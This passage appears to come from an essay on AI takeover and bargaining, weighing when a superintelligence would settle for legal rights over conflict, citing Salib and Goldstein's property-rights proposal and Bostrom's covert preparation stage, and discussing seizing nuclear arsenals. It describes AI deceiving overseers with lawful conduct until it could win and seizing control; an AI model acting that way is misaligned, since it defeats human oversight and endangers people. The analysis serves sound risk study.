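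$$s > p(1-d).$$

An AI with a 10% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy half of everything should settle for any lawful share above 5%. If its chance rose to 99% and the conflict would destroy only a twentieth, it would need more than 94%. An AI that disliked risk would settle for less in either case. Few people would agree to give an AI such a large share as 94%, so legal rights are most useful while AI is too weak to be sure of winning.

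Economists' standard reply is that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But human workers need food, land and energy. If a superintelligence could get more done by using those resources to run machines, it might prefer the resources to the trade. Horses could still pull carts after lorries became common, but most owners stopped paying to feed them.

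Property rights could also help an AI build rival capacity faster, since it could spend its earnings on factories and robots. That would make it less dependent on people and raise its chance of winning a later conflict. Salib and Goldstein's proposal may therefore make an early seizure of power less likely but leave people in a weaker position later, unless they keep control of something the AI needs or several AIs keep each other in check.

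An AI that meant to keep the bargain and one in Bostrom's stage of covert preparation would both pay their bills and obey the courts, so people could not tell them apart by their good behaviour. Waymo's crash record helps predict its future safety because next year's streets will be much like this year's. Years of lawful conduct by an AI that would lose a fight are weaker evidence of what it would do once it could win, because its situation would have changed.

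All of this assumes the AI bargains for its own goals, but developers might instead succeed in training a superintelligence to respect legitimate authority. Such a system could have a cure for a fatal disease and still wait for trials, regulatory approval and patients' consent, even though it could bypass them. It would then face much the same incompressible time as Insilico's drug does now, because it accepted the rules that create the wait.

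### What remains in the old institution's hands

If a superintelligence built rival power stations and hospitals so good that people deserted the old ones, a state with nuclear weapons would still have its missiles and the officers who guard them. An old reactor would still contain fuel after its customers switched to cheaper electricity, and its staff would have to keep the fuel cool. A laboratory that studied dangerous viruses would still have them in its freezers.

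Bypassing an institution may be enough for ordinary services, since patients who get better treatment elsewhere are no longer harmed by their old hospital's mistakes. But weapons, reactor fuel and stored viruses stay dangerous even if people stop relying on the institutions that hold them. A government might even become less willing to give up its missiles as a rival AI economy grew, because it keeps them in case someone else becomes too strong.

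To make those things safer, a superintelligence would have to take control of them or get the consent of the people who hold them. Taking control of a nuclear arsenal would require close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a failed attempt could start the war it was meant to prevent. Getting consent would mean going back to governments, with their negotiations, votes and inspections.
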